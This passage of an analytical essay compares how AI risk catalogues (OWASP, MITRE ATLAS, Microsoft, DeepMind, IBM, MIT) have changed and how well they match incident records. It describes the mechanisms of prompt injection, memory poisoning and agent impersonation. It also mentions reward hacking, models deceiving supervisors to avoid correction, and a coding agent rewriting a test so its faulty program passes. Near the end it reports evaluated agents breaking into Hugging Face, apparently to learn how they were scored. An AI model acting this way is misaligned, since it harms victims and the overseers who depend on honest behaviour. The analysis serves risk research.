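OWASP's page for the next edition is dated 3 August 2026, more than twenty months after the previous announcement. A press release followed on 2 September. For the first time, OWASP kept every category. It reordered eight and renamed one, according to Real Python. Akamai's *OWASP Top 10 LLM Applications 2026* also describes the existing risks as largely preserved.

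OWASP added no new categories in 2026, but it widened most of the old ones. The clearest example is the renamed category, System Prompt Leakage, which became Hidden Context Exposure and now covers everything the model receives that the user can't see. According to Invicti, that includes tool descriptions, retrieved policy documents, and developer instructions. OWASP treats exposure mainly as something that makes other attacks worse, since an attacker who knows an agent's tools can write a more precise injection.

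Theft of tool descriptions does not obviously fit the old category, whose name refers only to the system prompt. It might have fitted Sensitive Information Disclosure, which in version 1.1 covered confidential details of any kind. In September 2025, MITRE had already added a technique for discovering an agent's tool definitions. Hidden Context Exposure may therefore not have expanded the list's coverage, and it is probably not the first catalogue entry for the attack.

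The Prompt Injection entry now covers instructions hidden in images, audio and video, and injections that an attacker writes into a system's permanent memory. Hiding an instruction in a picture exploits the same weakness as hiding it in a web page. Injection into memory is harder to classify, because it closely resembles "AI Agent Context Poisoning", which MITRE listed separately in ATLAS. OWASP and MITRE both acknowledged the problem, but comparing entry names would reveal it only in ATLAS.

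Other additions are less novel than they sound. Improper Output Handling now explicitly covers programs that automatically load any web address in a model's answer. An attacker can exploit this by making the model include an image whose address contains the user's private conversation. Version 1.1 already described this attack in October 2023, under Prompt Injection. Improper Output Handling now also covers text with hidden control codes for a programmer's terminal, which looks like another case of unchecked output.

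OWASP also rewrote Unbounded Consumption around cost, because an attacker can spend very little and run up a large bill for the victim. Models that reason at length before they answer make this easier. The old entry on denial of service had mentioned high costs since version 0.5, so only the emphasis changed. Data and Model Poisoning includes the subversion of fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model, but version 1.1 had already included this. The scope of Vector and Embedding Weaknesses did not change.

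The table follows each category by its position. Version 1.1 also stands for versions 0.9 and 1.0.

| Category, with later names | Version 0.1, spring 2023 | Version 0.5, July 2023 | Version 1.1, October 2023 | 2025 edition, November 2024 | 2026 edition, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Data leakage; sensitive information disclosure | 2 | 7 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
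| Excessive agency | Absent | 8 | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| Supply chain | Absent | 5 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Training data poisoning; data and model poisoning | 10 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Denial of service; unbounded consumption | Absent | 4 | 4 | 10 | 6 |
| Overreliance; misinformation | 6 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 7 |
| System prompt leakage; hidden context exposure | Absent | Absent | Within 1 | 7 | 8 |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | Absent | Absent | Partly within 3 and 7 | 8 | 9 |
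| Insecure output handling; improper output handling | 4 and 5, by consequence | 2 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| Access controls; permission issues | 8 | 6 | Merged into 7 | No place | No place |
| Insecure plugins; insecure plugin design | Absent | 10 | 7 | Partly within 6 | Partly within 3 |
| Model theft | Absent | Absent | 10 | Partly within 10 | Partly within 6 |
| Inadequate sandboxing | 3 | No place | No place | No place | No place |
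| Inadequate AI alignment | 7 | No place | No place | No place | No place |
| Improper error handling | 9 | No place | No place | No place | No place |
| **Low count of expansions** | | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **High count of expansions** | | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The four candidates in version 0.5 are Denial of Service, Supply Chain, Excessive Agency and Insecure Plugins. No category of version 0.1 covered denial of service or supply chains, but both may have been taken from other taxonomies. OWASP's entry on supply chains cites MITRE's technique for the same attack, and its entry on denial of service cites a paper on energy-latency attacks, which NIST had listed in March. Model Theft may also have been taken from another taxonomy, so only the high count includes it. A low count of zero is more believable for OWASP than for NIST and ATLAS, where it seemed too strict. OWASP's categories are so broad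 that a new attack will usually fit one of them.

### A second list of ten

In December 2025, between the last two editions of its LLM list, OWASP published a separate Top 10 for Agentic Applications, with its own identifiers from ASI01 to ASI10. This raised the combined number of listed risks from ten to twenty within a month.

OWASP separates its LLM and agentic lists by the model's role. According to Invicti, the LLM list covers a model that is a component of an application, and the agentic list covers a model that acts, using tools and memory that lasts between sessions. Some failures belong on both lists. In the 2026 LLM list, the entries for Excessive Agency and Unbounded Consumption both refer readers to the agentic list.

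Goal hijacking and rogue agents may have no equivalent in a single exchange between a user and a model, as Real Python says, but that doesn't make them new to OWASP. Version 1.1 already described an assistant with access to a user's email that reads a malicious message and starts sending spam, which is goal hijacking in the ordinary sense of the words. If "rogue agents" covers agents that pursue aims nobody gave them, OWASP has also restored part of the alignment category it dropped in 2023. Under the coding rule, that part would keep its listing date from spring 2023.

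The coding rule doesn't work for the first edition of a new catalogue. Treating the agentic list as an extension of the LLM list would add nothing to the low count, because every entry coincides with the change of scope. It would add up to ten to the high count, though the true number of new failure classes is surely much smaller.

The agentic list also makes the 2026 edition harder to interpret. An agent failure that might have displaced a category on the LLM list could go on the agentic list instead. The August 2026 edition added no new categories. This may be because OWASP had learned of no new failure class since 2024, or because it had already published the new ones in the agentic list eight months earlier.

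### Entry, exit and rank

A category's first appearance shows that OWASP had recognized the failure by that date, possibly much earlier. The definition of prompt injection included system prompt theft sixteen months before system prompt theft had its own category. The intervals between editions add to the delay. In 2023, Wilson told ReversingLabs that he expected updates every six to twelve months, but the gaps after version 1.1 were thirteen months and more than twenty months. An entirely new attack described in December 2024 could not have entered the LLM list until August 2026.

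Removals from the list are worse evidence than additions. OWASP does not seem to have dropped any category because it discovered that an attack no longer worked. It moved or merged most of the content, and what it removed outright, such as theft by an insider, remains a danger. Categories compete for a fixed number of places, so OWASP drops one when its members find another that they consider more urgent or decide that two old ones can share a place.

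Rank is most obviously connected with opinion, and people often misread it. Invicti calls Excessive Agency the biggest climb of 2026, but by Invicti's own figures it rose three places, from sixth to third, while Unbounded Consumption rose four, from tenth to sixth. Excessive Agency has risen more since 2023, when it was eighth. Unbounded Consumption has only recovered part of an earlier fall, since its predecessor, Model Denial of Service, was fourth in version 1.1. Neither rise means that people had just discovered the risk.

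When a ranked list keeps the same ten categories, the total number of places gained must equal the number lost. In 2026, Excessive Agency, Unbounded Consumption and Misinformation rose a total of nine places. Improper Output Handling fell five. Supply Chain, Data and Model Poisoning, Hidden Context Exposure, and Vector and Embedding Weaknesses each fell one place and stayed in the same order relative to one another. The larger movements around these four categories are enough to explain their small falls.

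OWASP added incident records to its ranking method in 2026, and Misinformation ranked much higher in those records than in the vote. Its rise may therefore reflect the new method rather than a change in practitioners' views. Earlier changes in rank depended on votes, so they are better evidence of what practitioners thought. Supply Chain, for instance, rose from fifth to third in the 2025 edition, when Wilson called the AI supply chain "a dumpster fire of epic proportions" and pointed to real cases of poisoned models and data.

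But even a vote shows only how urgent a risk seems compared with nine others. Improper Output Handling fell from second in 2023 to fifth and then tenth, while OWASP extended it to more kinds of software. Specialists probably understand the failure better now than they did in 2023.

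## Academic catalogues of AI failure: successors, updates and collections

Academic catalogues rarely have editions, so changes have to be tracked in other ways. Sometimes the same group publishes a second catalogue a few years later. A few catalogues are "living", meaning their authors keep adding to them online. Other researchers collect existing catalogues, and the growth of the collection gives some idea of how much new material the field produces.

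Successors, updates and collections are all poor substitutes for a revised edition. A group's second catalogue may cover a different subject from its first, and updates to a living catalogue may overwrite earlier versions. A collection grows whenever its editors read more, even if nobody has discovered a new risk.

### Microsoft's catalogues of 2019 and 2025

In November 2019 Microsoft published *Failure Modes in Machine Learning*, written with researchers at Harvard. It lists seventeen failures, of which eleven involve an attacker and six do not. One of the six is reward hacking, in which a system trained by trial and error earns a high score without doing what its designers wanted. NIST's draft from the previous month did not include such failures because it covered only attacks.

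Microsoft's AI red team published a second catalogue, *Taxonomy of Failure Modes in Agentic AI Systems*, in April 2025. It covers only agents, so most of the differences between the two lists come from the change of scope. For instance, the second list has no entry for membership inference, but that doesn't mean Microsoft no longer considers the attack a risk.

Unusually, Microsoft labels every entry in the 2025 catalogue as either novel or existing. A novel failure had not appeared in AI systems without agents. An existing failure had, but agents make it more likely or more harmful. The labels describe where a failure can happen, not when people recognized it, so a failure that needs several agents counts as novel even if researchers had been describing it for years.

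Some of the failures labelled novel already appear in older catalogues. "Agent compromise", which Microsoft labels novel, covers an attacker who gives an agent new instructions to subvert its purpose. In October 2023, eighteen months before Microsoft's entry, OWASP described an email assistant that reads a malicious message and starts sending spam. Microsoft's entry also covers tampering with the agent's model, but this is model poisoning, an even older category.

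"Organizational knowledge loss" is another doubtful case. It occurs when a company hands a task to agents and eventually nobody on the staff remembers how to do it. One category in MIT's August 2024 catalogue already included people who delegate key decisions to AI and become "cognitively enfeebled". Microsoft usefully applies the idea to organizations, but I expect most readers of the older definition would have put Microsoft's case in that category.

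Microsoft has a better argument for "agent injection" and "agent impersonation". In the first, an attacker adds a malicious agent to a group of cooperating agents, and in the second, that agent poses as one the others trust. The closest older entry, prompt injection, covers adding text to a system but not adding an agent. Impostors are an old problem on ordinary computer networks, though, so the coding rule would probably also label any expansion here an "import".

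The label "existing" can also mislead. Microsoft applied it to memory poisoning, presumably because chatbots without tools could already store memories. Five months later, MITRE added the same attack to ATLAS as "AI Agent Context Poisoning", and it was that release's strongest candidate for a new failure class. A count of only Microsoft's novel entries would omit it.

### Two versions from DeepMind

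Laura Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* as a preprint in December 2021 and *Taxonomy of Risks posed by Language Models* at a conference in 2022. Both papers cover the same subject, so they are easier to compare than Microsoft's pair.

The preprint reviews 21 risks in six areas, and *Who Sees the Risk?* (Yadav, Gajcin and colleagues, 2025) gives the same figures for the conference paper. Two areas have new names. "Discrimination, Exclusion and Toxicity" became "Discrimination, Hate speech and Exclusion", and "Automation, Access, and Environmental Harms" became "Environmental and Socioeconomic Harms". Both changes look like renamings, and the set of areas did not expand.

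The conference paper added a distinction between risks already observed and risks the researchers only anticipated, similar to the grades of evidence in ATLAS. A later version could record an important change by moving a risk from "anticipated" to "observed", without adding anything to the list.

DeepMind's six areas barely cover models that misbehave by themselves or attacks on models. In *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues at MIT (2024) tried to sort several hundred risks from other catalogues into these areas. The risks that most often failed to fit concerned the safety and limitations of AI systems, security vulnerabilities, and failures of competition and governance. DeepMind's team had set out to cover ethical and social harms from language models, so these gaps are weak evidence of what the team knew in 2022.

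### IBM's AI Risk Atlas

IBM's atlas is a living catalogue, and its main readers are companies deciding whether to deploy an AI system. It grew out of a white paper by IBM's AI ethics board. Bagehorn, Brimijoin and colleagues (2025), in *AI Risk Atlas*, describe it as it stood in March 2025, with risks in four categories according to where they originate: input, inference, output and non-technical. (Inference is the stage at which a trained model is in use.)

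IBM's list of definitions has 67 entries, of which 16 concern training data, 12 inference, 21 output and 18 non-technical matters such as documentation and jobs. IBM also tags 11 entries as "traditional", 32 as "amplified" and 24 as "specific", apparently according to whether the risk existed before generative AI, got worse with it or began with it.

IBM's tags come closer than most catalogues to an official statement of which risks are new, but they need checking, as Microsoft's labels do. IBM tags "Decision bias" as traditional and "Output bias" as specific. The first would cover a program that unfairly rejects women's loan applications, and the second an image generator that draws every nurse as a woman. These are different harms, but skewed training data can cause either. The "specific" tag on output bias therefore reflects what generative models produce more than it reflects a new cause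 of failure.

The number of entries also overstates the number of failure classes. The atlas has one entry for extraction attacks and another for attribute inference attacks, in which someone works out sensitive facts about people in the training data. The two definitions are nearly identical, and the one for extraction begins "An attribute inference attack". The entry for prompt priming, or steering a model towards revealing a certain kind of information, gives the dangers of jailbreaking as its reason for concern. A program that grouped entries by their text could easily merge ones that IBM meant to keep separate.

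By October 2026 the atlas had a fifth group. Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues (2026), in *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance*, list its groups as training data, inference, output, non-technical and agentic. Only the agentic group is new, since the definitions of March 2025 already used "training data" in place of "input".

IBM must have written new entries for the new group or rewritten old ones for agents, because none of the 67 entries of March 2025 is about a system that acts through tools. The number of new failure classes is still unclear, because a new entry may only refine an old one. For example, an entry on trusting an agent too much would refine "Over- or under-reliance", and one on an agent that leaks a customer's records would refine "Exposing personal information".

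Golpayegani and colleagues name the group but do not list its contents. It is therefore safest to code the revision as a change of scope, made at some point in the nineteen months between the two papers, with an unknown number of expansions. That period dates the change less precisely than a single monthly release of ATLAS would.

### The growth of MIT's collection

The MIT AI Risk Repository is a database of risks gathered from other catalogues, which its editors call frameworks. Slattery and colleagues reported 777 risks from 43 frameworks in August 2024. The March 2026 version of their paper reports 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks. The number of known AI risks thus appears to have more than doubled in nineteen months.

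The table combines those figures with the release history in the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025). The total for April 2025 comes from the law firm Burges Salmon's *MIT living AI Risk Repository*. The total for December 2024 is approximate because MIT rounds the number of additions, but it agrees with the "over 1000" in the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Updates* (2024).

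| Version | Date | Frameworks | Risks | Risks per framework | Subdomains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | August 2024 | 43 | 777 | 18.1 | 23 |
| 2 | December 2024 | 56 | about 1,070 | about 19 | 23 |
| 3 | April 2025 | 65 | 1,612 | 24.8 | 24 |
| 4 | December 2025 | 74 | 1,725 | 23.3 | 24 |

The number of frameworks rose by 72%, and the number of risks by 122%. The average number of risks per framework therefore rose from 18.1 to 23.3. The 31 frameworks added after the first version contributed 948 risks, an average of nearly 31 each.

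That average hides a large difference between releases. Version 3 added nine frameworks with about 60 risks each. Version 4 also added nine, but the total rose by only 113 risks, or fewer than 13 per framework. A few very detailed documents in one batch would be enough to produce this difference, so it is not good evidence that the field discovered risks almost ten times as fast in the four months before April 2025 as in the eight months after.

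The MIT AI Risk Repository announced about 200 new risk categories in version 4, but its total rose by 113. The editors may have removed or combined some old entries, or they may have counted differently for the announcement. In the first case, the net growth would hide removals, as it does for ATLAS.

A catalogue's growth also depends on what readers suggest and what the editors accept. Between May 2024 and March 2025, Slattery and colleagues received 44 suggestions and included 22. Between March and December 2025, they received 78 and included nine.

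The date a framework enters the collection is a poor guide to when its contents were new. In December 2025, MIT was partly catching up on earlier work. Of the nine frameworks it added, four were published that year, four dated from 2024, and one was a 2023 British government paper written for that year's AI Safety Summit.

### Statements and classes

The database counts statements, which is the main reason not to read its total as the number of known failures. When a framework describes a risk, the editors copy the description into the database as its authors presented it, with the quotation and page number. If ten frameworks warn about hallucination, the database gains ten or more entries, but the number of failure classes stays the same.

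This is a sensible way to build a collection because it lets readers see who said what and keeps the editors from merging two risks whose authors meant different things. Slattery and colleagues note that authors use the same word, such as "privacy", for different concepts. But a total built this way measures how much people have written about AI risk.

The database counts revisions of a single catalogue separately. It includes DeepMind's papers of 2021 and 2022 and a third by Weidinger and others from 2023. The MIT editors borrowed descriptions from all three for their coding rules and said the papers contained "near-identical risks". The collection also has both version 0.5 and version 1.0 of a safety benchmark from MLCommons, an industry consortium. MIT's total could therefore grow even if revisions added no new ideas.

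Yadav and colleagues accurately call the repository's original 777 entries "risk statements". Burges Salmon writes of 1,612 "unique risk entries", which readers could mistake for 1,612 different risks. Each entry is unique only in that it comes from a particular place in a particular document.

The repository's 24 subdomains set a rough lower limit on the number of distinct classes of risk, because each contains at least one. The real number is surely much higher, since one subdomain covers all vulnerabilities of AI systems and attacks on them, including every attack in NIST's taxonomy. The repository's 1,725 statements set an equally unhelpful upper limit. A better estimate would require sorting the statements by mechanism, but Slattery and colleagues sorted them by cause and by kind of harm, and left 219 outside their categories of harm.

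The database is too incomplete to give a true upper limit. Its editors exclude catalogues that cover only one category of risk or one industry, so a list devoted to attacks, like NIST's, would seem to be excluded. If so, a newly discovered attack would reach the database only after somebody mentioned it in a broader framework.

### What changed in MIT's own categories

MIT's categories are a more promising record of change than its totals, because the editors revise the categories only when the statements don't fit them. The seven domains, which include "misinformation" and "privacy and security", each have several subdomains. All seven have remained in every release, with small changes in wording.

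The editors made their largest changes before the first release. They began with DeepMind's six areas, added a seventh for the safety, failures and limitations of AI systems, and then revised the subdomains as they coded more statements. One working version had a subdomain for lethal autonomous weapons, which they later folded into a broader subdomain on weapons and cyberattacks. They also split "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values", because it mixed what a system does with what it can do, and put the latter in a separate subdomain called "AI possessing dangerous capabilities".

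These were refinements and mergers in an unpublished draft, so none has its own listing date. They are still good evidence of how categories come about, because the editors changed the list of subdomains several times in those months as they read other people's findings, without discovering anything about AI themselves.

Since the first release, MIT has added one subdomain, on multi-agent risks. It covers harm from interactions between AI systems, including conflict, collusion and cascading failures, in which one system's error spreads to others. The subdomain was absent in December 2024 and present in version 3 (April 2025).

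Under the coding rule, part of this subdomain is an expansion. Two pricing programs that learn to keep prices high together don't clearly fit any of the 23 older subdomains, since this can happen without a malfunction or an attack. Other parts were already covered. For example, a security hole in a group of agents would have fitted the subdomain on vulnerabilities and attacks.

The addition was probably an import too. The Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds research on how AI systems interact, had published *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* in early 2025. The foundation's announcement, *New Report*, names miscoordination, conflict and collusion as the three main ways such systems can fail. MIT's definition uses two of these terms, and Slattery and colleagues cite the report when discussing the subject. The addition therefore belongs only in the high count.

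MIT can create a category on the basis of a single document, so a category's existence is weak evidence of agreement in the field. By March 2026, only 7% of the 74 frameworks in the collection covered multi-agent risks, the new subdomain. Only two covered the welfare of AI systems, which had been a subdomain from the start.

Subdomain numbers can mislead readers who compare versions, as OWASP's numbers can. In the first version of the paper, subdomain 4.2 is cyberattacks and weapons and 4.3 is fraud and manipulation. On the repository's current website, MIT AI Risk Repository's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, the two have swapped numbers.

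### Models that misbehave without an attacker

Unlike NIST's taxonomy and ATLAS, the academic catalogues cover failures with no adversary, but very unevenly. Nearly all list simple errors, such as false statements and poor accuracy. Fewer list failures in which a system competently pursues the wrong goal, as in reward hacking, or misleads the people supervising it.

| Catalogue | Errors | Reward hacking | Deceptive behavior by a model |
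|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, November 2019 | Listed, for example when conditions change after training | Listed | No entry |
| DeepMind, 2021 and 2022 | Listed under misinformation | No area for it | No area for it |
| MIT, August 2024 | Listed | Within a subdomain | Within two subdomains |
| IBM, March 2025 | Listed, for example as hallucination | No entry | No entry |
| Microsoft, April 2025 | Listed, for example as hallucination | No entry of that name | No entry of that name |

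Reward hacking appears in the table in 2019, disappears, returns in 2024 and disappears again because the catalogues have different purposes, not because the field forgot about it. DeepMind's covers harm to society from language models. IBM's is for companies that mostly buy or adapt models, and a company choosing a chatbot for its customers may worry more about copyright than about how the model's maker rewarded it in training.

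MIT's listing also came well after the idea was in circulation, so its date, August 2024, is almost no evidence of when anyone first worried about misaligned machines. Slattery and colleagues found that 46% of the documents in their first version discussed AI systems that pursue their own goals in conflict with human ones. They based their classification of causes on a 2016 taxonomy by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, which already included systems that become dangerous independently, without anyone intending it or making a mistake.

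MIT's categories have no separate entry for reward hacking or deception, so searching the category names would miss both. The two terms appear in the definition of the subdomain on conflicting goals, reward hacking as one way developers can introduce bad behavior during training, and deception as something a misaligned system might use to gain power. Deception also appears under dangerous capabilities, where the deceiver may be a criminal using a model that follows instructions.

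The classification by cause separates these cases better. In the March 2026 version, 18% of the statements describe harm that people cause on purpose after a system is deployed. An AI system causes the harm unintentionally at that stage in 14% of the statements, and intentionally in 5%. "Intentional" here means only that the harm is an expected result of pursuing a goal. Harm from a model that deceives its supervisors to avoid correction would count as intentional, and harm from one that invents a legal precedent would count as unintentional.

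Over the same period, the number of statements that give an AI system's own decisions or actions as the cause rose from roughly 400 to more than 700, so their falling share, from 51% to 42%, doesn't necessarily mean less concern about misbehaving models. The share fell because the total more than doubled and the newly added documents contained relatively more statements about people and about mixed or unclear causes.

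If IBM's atlas adds failures of this kind, they will most likely appear in its new agentic group, because a model that can act has more ways to pursue a wrong goal than one that only writes. In March 2025 the atlas's closest entries were "Poor model accuracy", for a system that does its task badly, and "Improper usage", for a system used for the wrong task. A coding agent that rewrites a test so that its faulty program passes fits neither definition well.

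## Whether listed failures match recorded incidents

A catalogue of AI failures can omit a failure that is already causing harm and include an attack that has never hurt anyone outside a laboratory. Recognizing a failure class means being able to describe how it works and distinguish it from others. Observing harm from it means that someone suffered a loss, noticed it and traced it to that failure. For example, MITRE learned of PoisonGPT from researchers who altered a model to show that it could be done, while the attack on a tax authority's facial recognition system had already caused heavy losses when it became a case study.

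The date a failure was first listed can't be treated as the date it first caused harm. MITRE and OWASP have each tried to connect their catalogues to evidence of real attacks, MITRE by grading its techniques and OWASP by comparing its members' votes with a collection of incidents.

### The three grades in ATLAS

MITRE grades "technique maturity" by whether a technique has worked in research (feasible), in a realistic exercise (demonstrated) or for a "threat actor" in a real incident (realized). The grades don't measure damage, so a technique that is only feasible could do far more harm than a realized one has done.

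The release notes that introduced the grades don't list how many techniques have each grade. The grades are in ATLAS's data file, so a count has to come from there and applies only to that release.

A series restricted to realized techniques would in effect hold ATLAS to ATT&CK's stricter standard of evidence. It would be shorter, and familiar computer crime would probably make up a larger share of it. PoisonGPT would support a grade of "demonstrated" at most, while the ShadowRay thefts, which exploited ordinary software around AI models, would qualify as "realized". Someone using the restricted series to study new kinds of AI failure might find many of them missing.

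The dates would also be wrong, because the file pairs each technique's current grade with the date MITRE created its entry. Suppose MITRE listed a technique in 2021 because of a laboratory result and regraded it as realized in 2026 after a real attack. Filtering the 2026 file would date the technique to 2021, five years before anyone used it in a real attack. Comparing successive releases would reveal the regrading, but only back to September 2025, when the grades began. A better method would be to date each technique by the earliest real attack among its case studies.

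Broad techniques are also more likely to count as realized, because one real attack of any variety is enough. If MITRE split such a technique into four sub-techniques, three of them might have only laboratory evidence. The proportion of realized entries would fall even though the real attacks were the same.

### OWASP's vote and its incident record

MITRE's grades apply only to attacks, but OWASP's comparison also includes unintended failures. For the 2026 edition of its LLM list, OWASP collected 7,714 incident records. ReversingLabs reports that they came from public vulnerability databases and one database of harms caused by AI. Invicti mentions only the vulnerability databases. This omission is important because those databases list flaws in particular products and would rarely include a chatbot giving somebody false information.

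Steve Wilson told ReversingLabs that the project built classifiers, programs that sorted the records. They sorted 6,639 records and set aside the other 1,075, or 14%, for lack of detail. ReversingLabs' account doesn't name the databases or describe how the classifiers worked. It also gives no error rate, so a reader can't tell whether a small difference between two categories is real.

Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026) reports that the project's leaders defended giving incidents 25% of the weight and the vote 75%. They called the list a "consensus product" and argued that one noisy year of data shouldn't overrule practitioners. They thought 25% was enough to move an entry by one tier where the vote and the incident record differed widely. Their caution seems reasonable given how little they have published about the data.

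Prompt injection and Misinformation had the largest gaps between their rank in the practitioner vote and their rank by recorded incidents. Practitioners voted prompt injection first, but it would have missed the top ten on incidents alone, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, which cites OWASP's text. Misinformation ranked near the bottom in the vote but near the top by incidents. In the final list, prompt injection stayed first and Misinformation rose two places to seventh.

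Prompt injection missed the top ten, so OWASP must have sorted the incidents into at least eleven categories. If each record went into a single category, injection had at most 603 of the 6,639, because at least ten other categories had as many or more. The tenth-placed category had at most 663, so the 1,075 discarded records could have put injection in the top ten. If 702 of them were injections, it would certainly have made the list, since ten other categories with at least 702 records each would bring the total above 7,714, the number of records including those discarded. So many injections among the discarded records is unlikely, but it would be useful to know what those records were about.

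It is also unclear how OWASP combined the vote with the record. The simplest method would be a weighted average of an entry's two ranks. Prompt injection, first in the vote and eleventh at best in the record, would score at least 3.5 (0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11). If Sensitive Information Disclosure came second in both, it would score 2 and take first place. Prompt injection stayed first, so OWASP must have used another method. It may have averaged scores instead of ranks, and a large enough lead in the vote would then have kept injection on top. However, Invicti says injection stayed first mainly because of OWASP's explanation for the low incident count. If so, OWASP used judgment as well as a formula to choose the top entry.

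### Did they agree about Excessive Agency?

Published accounts differ on where the practitioner vote and the incident data agreed most. Invicti calls Sensitive Information Disclosure "the one entry where vote and incident data fully agree", but later in the same article says they agree most clearly on Excessive Agency. Infosecurity Magazine says, citing OWASP's report, that the two correspond closely on disclosure, and it describes the rise of Excessive Agency as the practitioners' opinion. Help Net Security attributes that rise to both the vote and the data.

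The statement in OWASP's press release that appears to settle the matter in favor of Excessive Agency comes from Michael Bargury of Zenity and isn't a finding by the project's leaders. Zenity sells security for AI agents and is a sponsor or supporter of the project.

These accounts are compatible if the vote and the incident record agreed on both entries, which is probably what happened. None of the accounts gives Excessive Agency's rank in the record, though, so how closely they agreed is unknown. Any agreement is only about how common such incidents are now. The record can't show that they became more common as Excessive Agency rose from sixth place to third, because OWASP had no incident data for earlier editions and based the sixth-place ranking on votes alone.

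### Do defenses explain the missing injections?

OWASP attributes the low number of recorded prompt injections to a "defense effect". It argues that security teams work so hard against prompt injection that "fewer clean exploits reach a public database". If so, the number of recorded injections understates the risk.

This could well be part of the explanation. Companies spend money on filtering inputs and restricting what models can do, and an attack that fails leaves little to report. But the same OWASP document advises readers to assume that the model will be fooled. Wilson told ReversingLabs that people once thought developers could prevent injection by being careful enough, as they can with SQL injection, but that this belief had proved false. He also thinks attackers are improving faster than models are learning to detect them. If he is right, it would be odd for defenses to have pushed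 injection below ten other kinds of failure.

Prompt injections may be missing from incident records because defenses limit the damage instead of stopping the injection. An attacker may fool a model that has no access to anything valuable, and nobody files a report. This explanation is plausible, but it implies that successful injections are common and mostly harmless, not that teams block them.

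Attention to a flaw can also raise its recorded count. Researchers who look hard for injection flaws will find more of them, and some will report them to vulnerability databases even if no criminal has used them. OWASP's explanation holds only if better protection lowers the count more than extra searching raises it.

Invicti's article calls injection through images, audio and video "mostly undefended", so comparing these attacks with text injections could test whether defenses are the main reason so few text injections are recorded. If they are, a larger share of attempts through images, audio and video should succeed.

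There are at least four other explanations, and each predicts something different.

| Why the record has few injections | What else should be true | Data that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Defenses stop them | Poorly defended applications suffer more of them | Attempts and successes for applications with different defenses |
| Victims and vendors don't report them | Private files contain a larger share of injections than public databases | Records of insurers and incident responders |
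| The records name the consequence, not the cause | Other ways into a system are undercounted too | A sample recoded by cause, with several categories allowed |
| The classifiers miss them | Human readers find injections in other categories and among the discarded records | A random sample checked by hand |
| Attackers seldom try | Even undefended systems see few attempts | Decoy applications with no defenses |

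Reporting habits probably affect the rankings a good deal. A company that runs its own chatbot can fix an injection flaw without telling anyone, and a victim may never learn that a hidden instruction was responsible. False answers are easier to notice and attract press coverage. Misinformation may therefore rank high largely because OWASP included a database of harms. Separate rankings for that database and the vulnerability databases would show how much its inclusion mattered.

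The distinction between cause and consequence may matter even more. DCOD's *OWASP Top 10 LLM 2026* (2026), a French-language analysis, describes OWASP's diagram of the ten risks as three concentric rings. Prompt injection, supply chain and poisoning are in the outer ring, as entry points for an attack. Excessive agency, hidden context exposure, vector weaknesses and poor output handling are in the middle ring, where they pass an attack on or amplify it. Disclosure, excessive consumption and misinformation are in the center, as the final impacts.

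One attack can involve three listed failures. If a hidden instruction makes an agent with too many permissions send out customer records, the report will probably describe a data leak, because that is what the customers noticed. A classifier that had to choose one category might well choose disclosure, and the count would then omit the prompt injection that caused the incident.

Classifying incidents by consequence would help explain why injection ranks low, while Misinformation ranks high and disclosure also does well. The defense effect explains only injection's rank. However, classification by consequence fits Unbounded Consumption less well. That category is also a final impact, so it should have done well in the incident record, but Help Net Security attributes its climb to practitioners. Perhaps companies seldom publicize large computing bills.

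OWASP has elsewhere placed a single incident in several categories. According to the website Claw Times, OWASP's round-up of incidents for the first quarter of 2026 includes a breach of Mexican government agencies by attackers who used AI tools. The round-up lists the breach under Excessive Agency, Sensitive Information Disclosure and an entry on the agentic list. If the classifiers for the 2026 ranking could also choose several categories, the argument from consequences is weaker, and the limit of 603 injections no longer holds.

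How well listed failures match recorded incidents also depends on what counts as an incident. *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents*, a public dataset, maps each of its entries to OWASP's categories and to ATLAS. Besides real attacks, it includes disclosed vulnerabilities, laboratory attacks, red team findings and an entry for each test in a popular program that scans language models for weaknesses. Prompt injection would presumably rank much higher in such a collection because researchers demonstrate it so often.

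An announcement of the same dataset gives its size as 7,725 entries, only eleven more than OWASP's collection. The similar sizes may be a coincidence, since the dataset draws on far more kinds of source than accounts of OWASP's collection mention, and it excludes harms from bias or unfairness unless they involve a security problem. Its entries are also graded "curated", "reviewed" or "auto", which shows that records in a large collection can differ widely in how carefully people have checked them.

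### What the misinformation gap means

OWASP's voters are mostly security specialists, who focus on attackers, so it isn't surprising that they ranked a failure with no attacker near the bottom. The project's leaders argue that this failure has become more serious because other software now acts on a model's output. An invented fact in a chat window may mislead one reader, but in an automated system it can trigger a payment or a change to a program.

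Security vendor Mend.io's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* goes further and says the record shows that "the most expensive failures" have no attacker. If the ranking is based on the number of incidents, it can't show which failures are most expensive. Twenty engineers who each lose an afternoon to an imaginary bug count as twenty incidents, while the theft of a company's customer database counts as one. Voters may have ranked Misinformation low because they weighed severity as well as frequency. Advait Patel, a security engineer quoted by ReversingLabs, similarly thinks the vote measures what practitioners worry about, while the data measure what has caused harm.

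The two disagreements are about prompt injection and overreliance on false output. OWASP has listed both since the first draft of 2023, so neither is a newly recognized failure class. The incident record led OWASP to change its estimate of how often one of them occurs, which is useful information that a list of entries and listing dates would not show.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating for their skill at cyberattacks broke into Hugging Face, the company that runs the largest public library of AI models. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) traces the attack to a swarm of these agents. METR, which evaluates AI systems, concluded in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents had cooperated and that their main aim seemed to be to understand how the evaluation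 scored them.

The incident is a good test of the catalogues' coverage because no outside attacker directed the agents. Under the coding rule, the case goes where an editor would have filed it the day before it happened. The table uses the catalogues as they were that day, so OWASP's LLM list is the 2025 edition.

| Catalogue | Closest entry | How well it fits |
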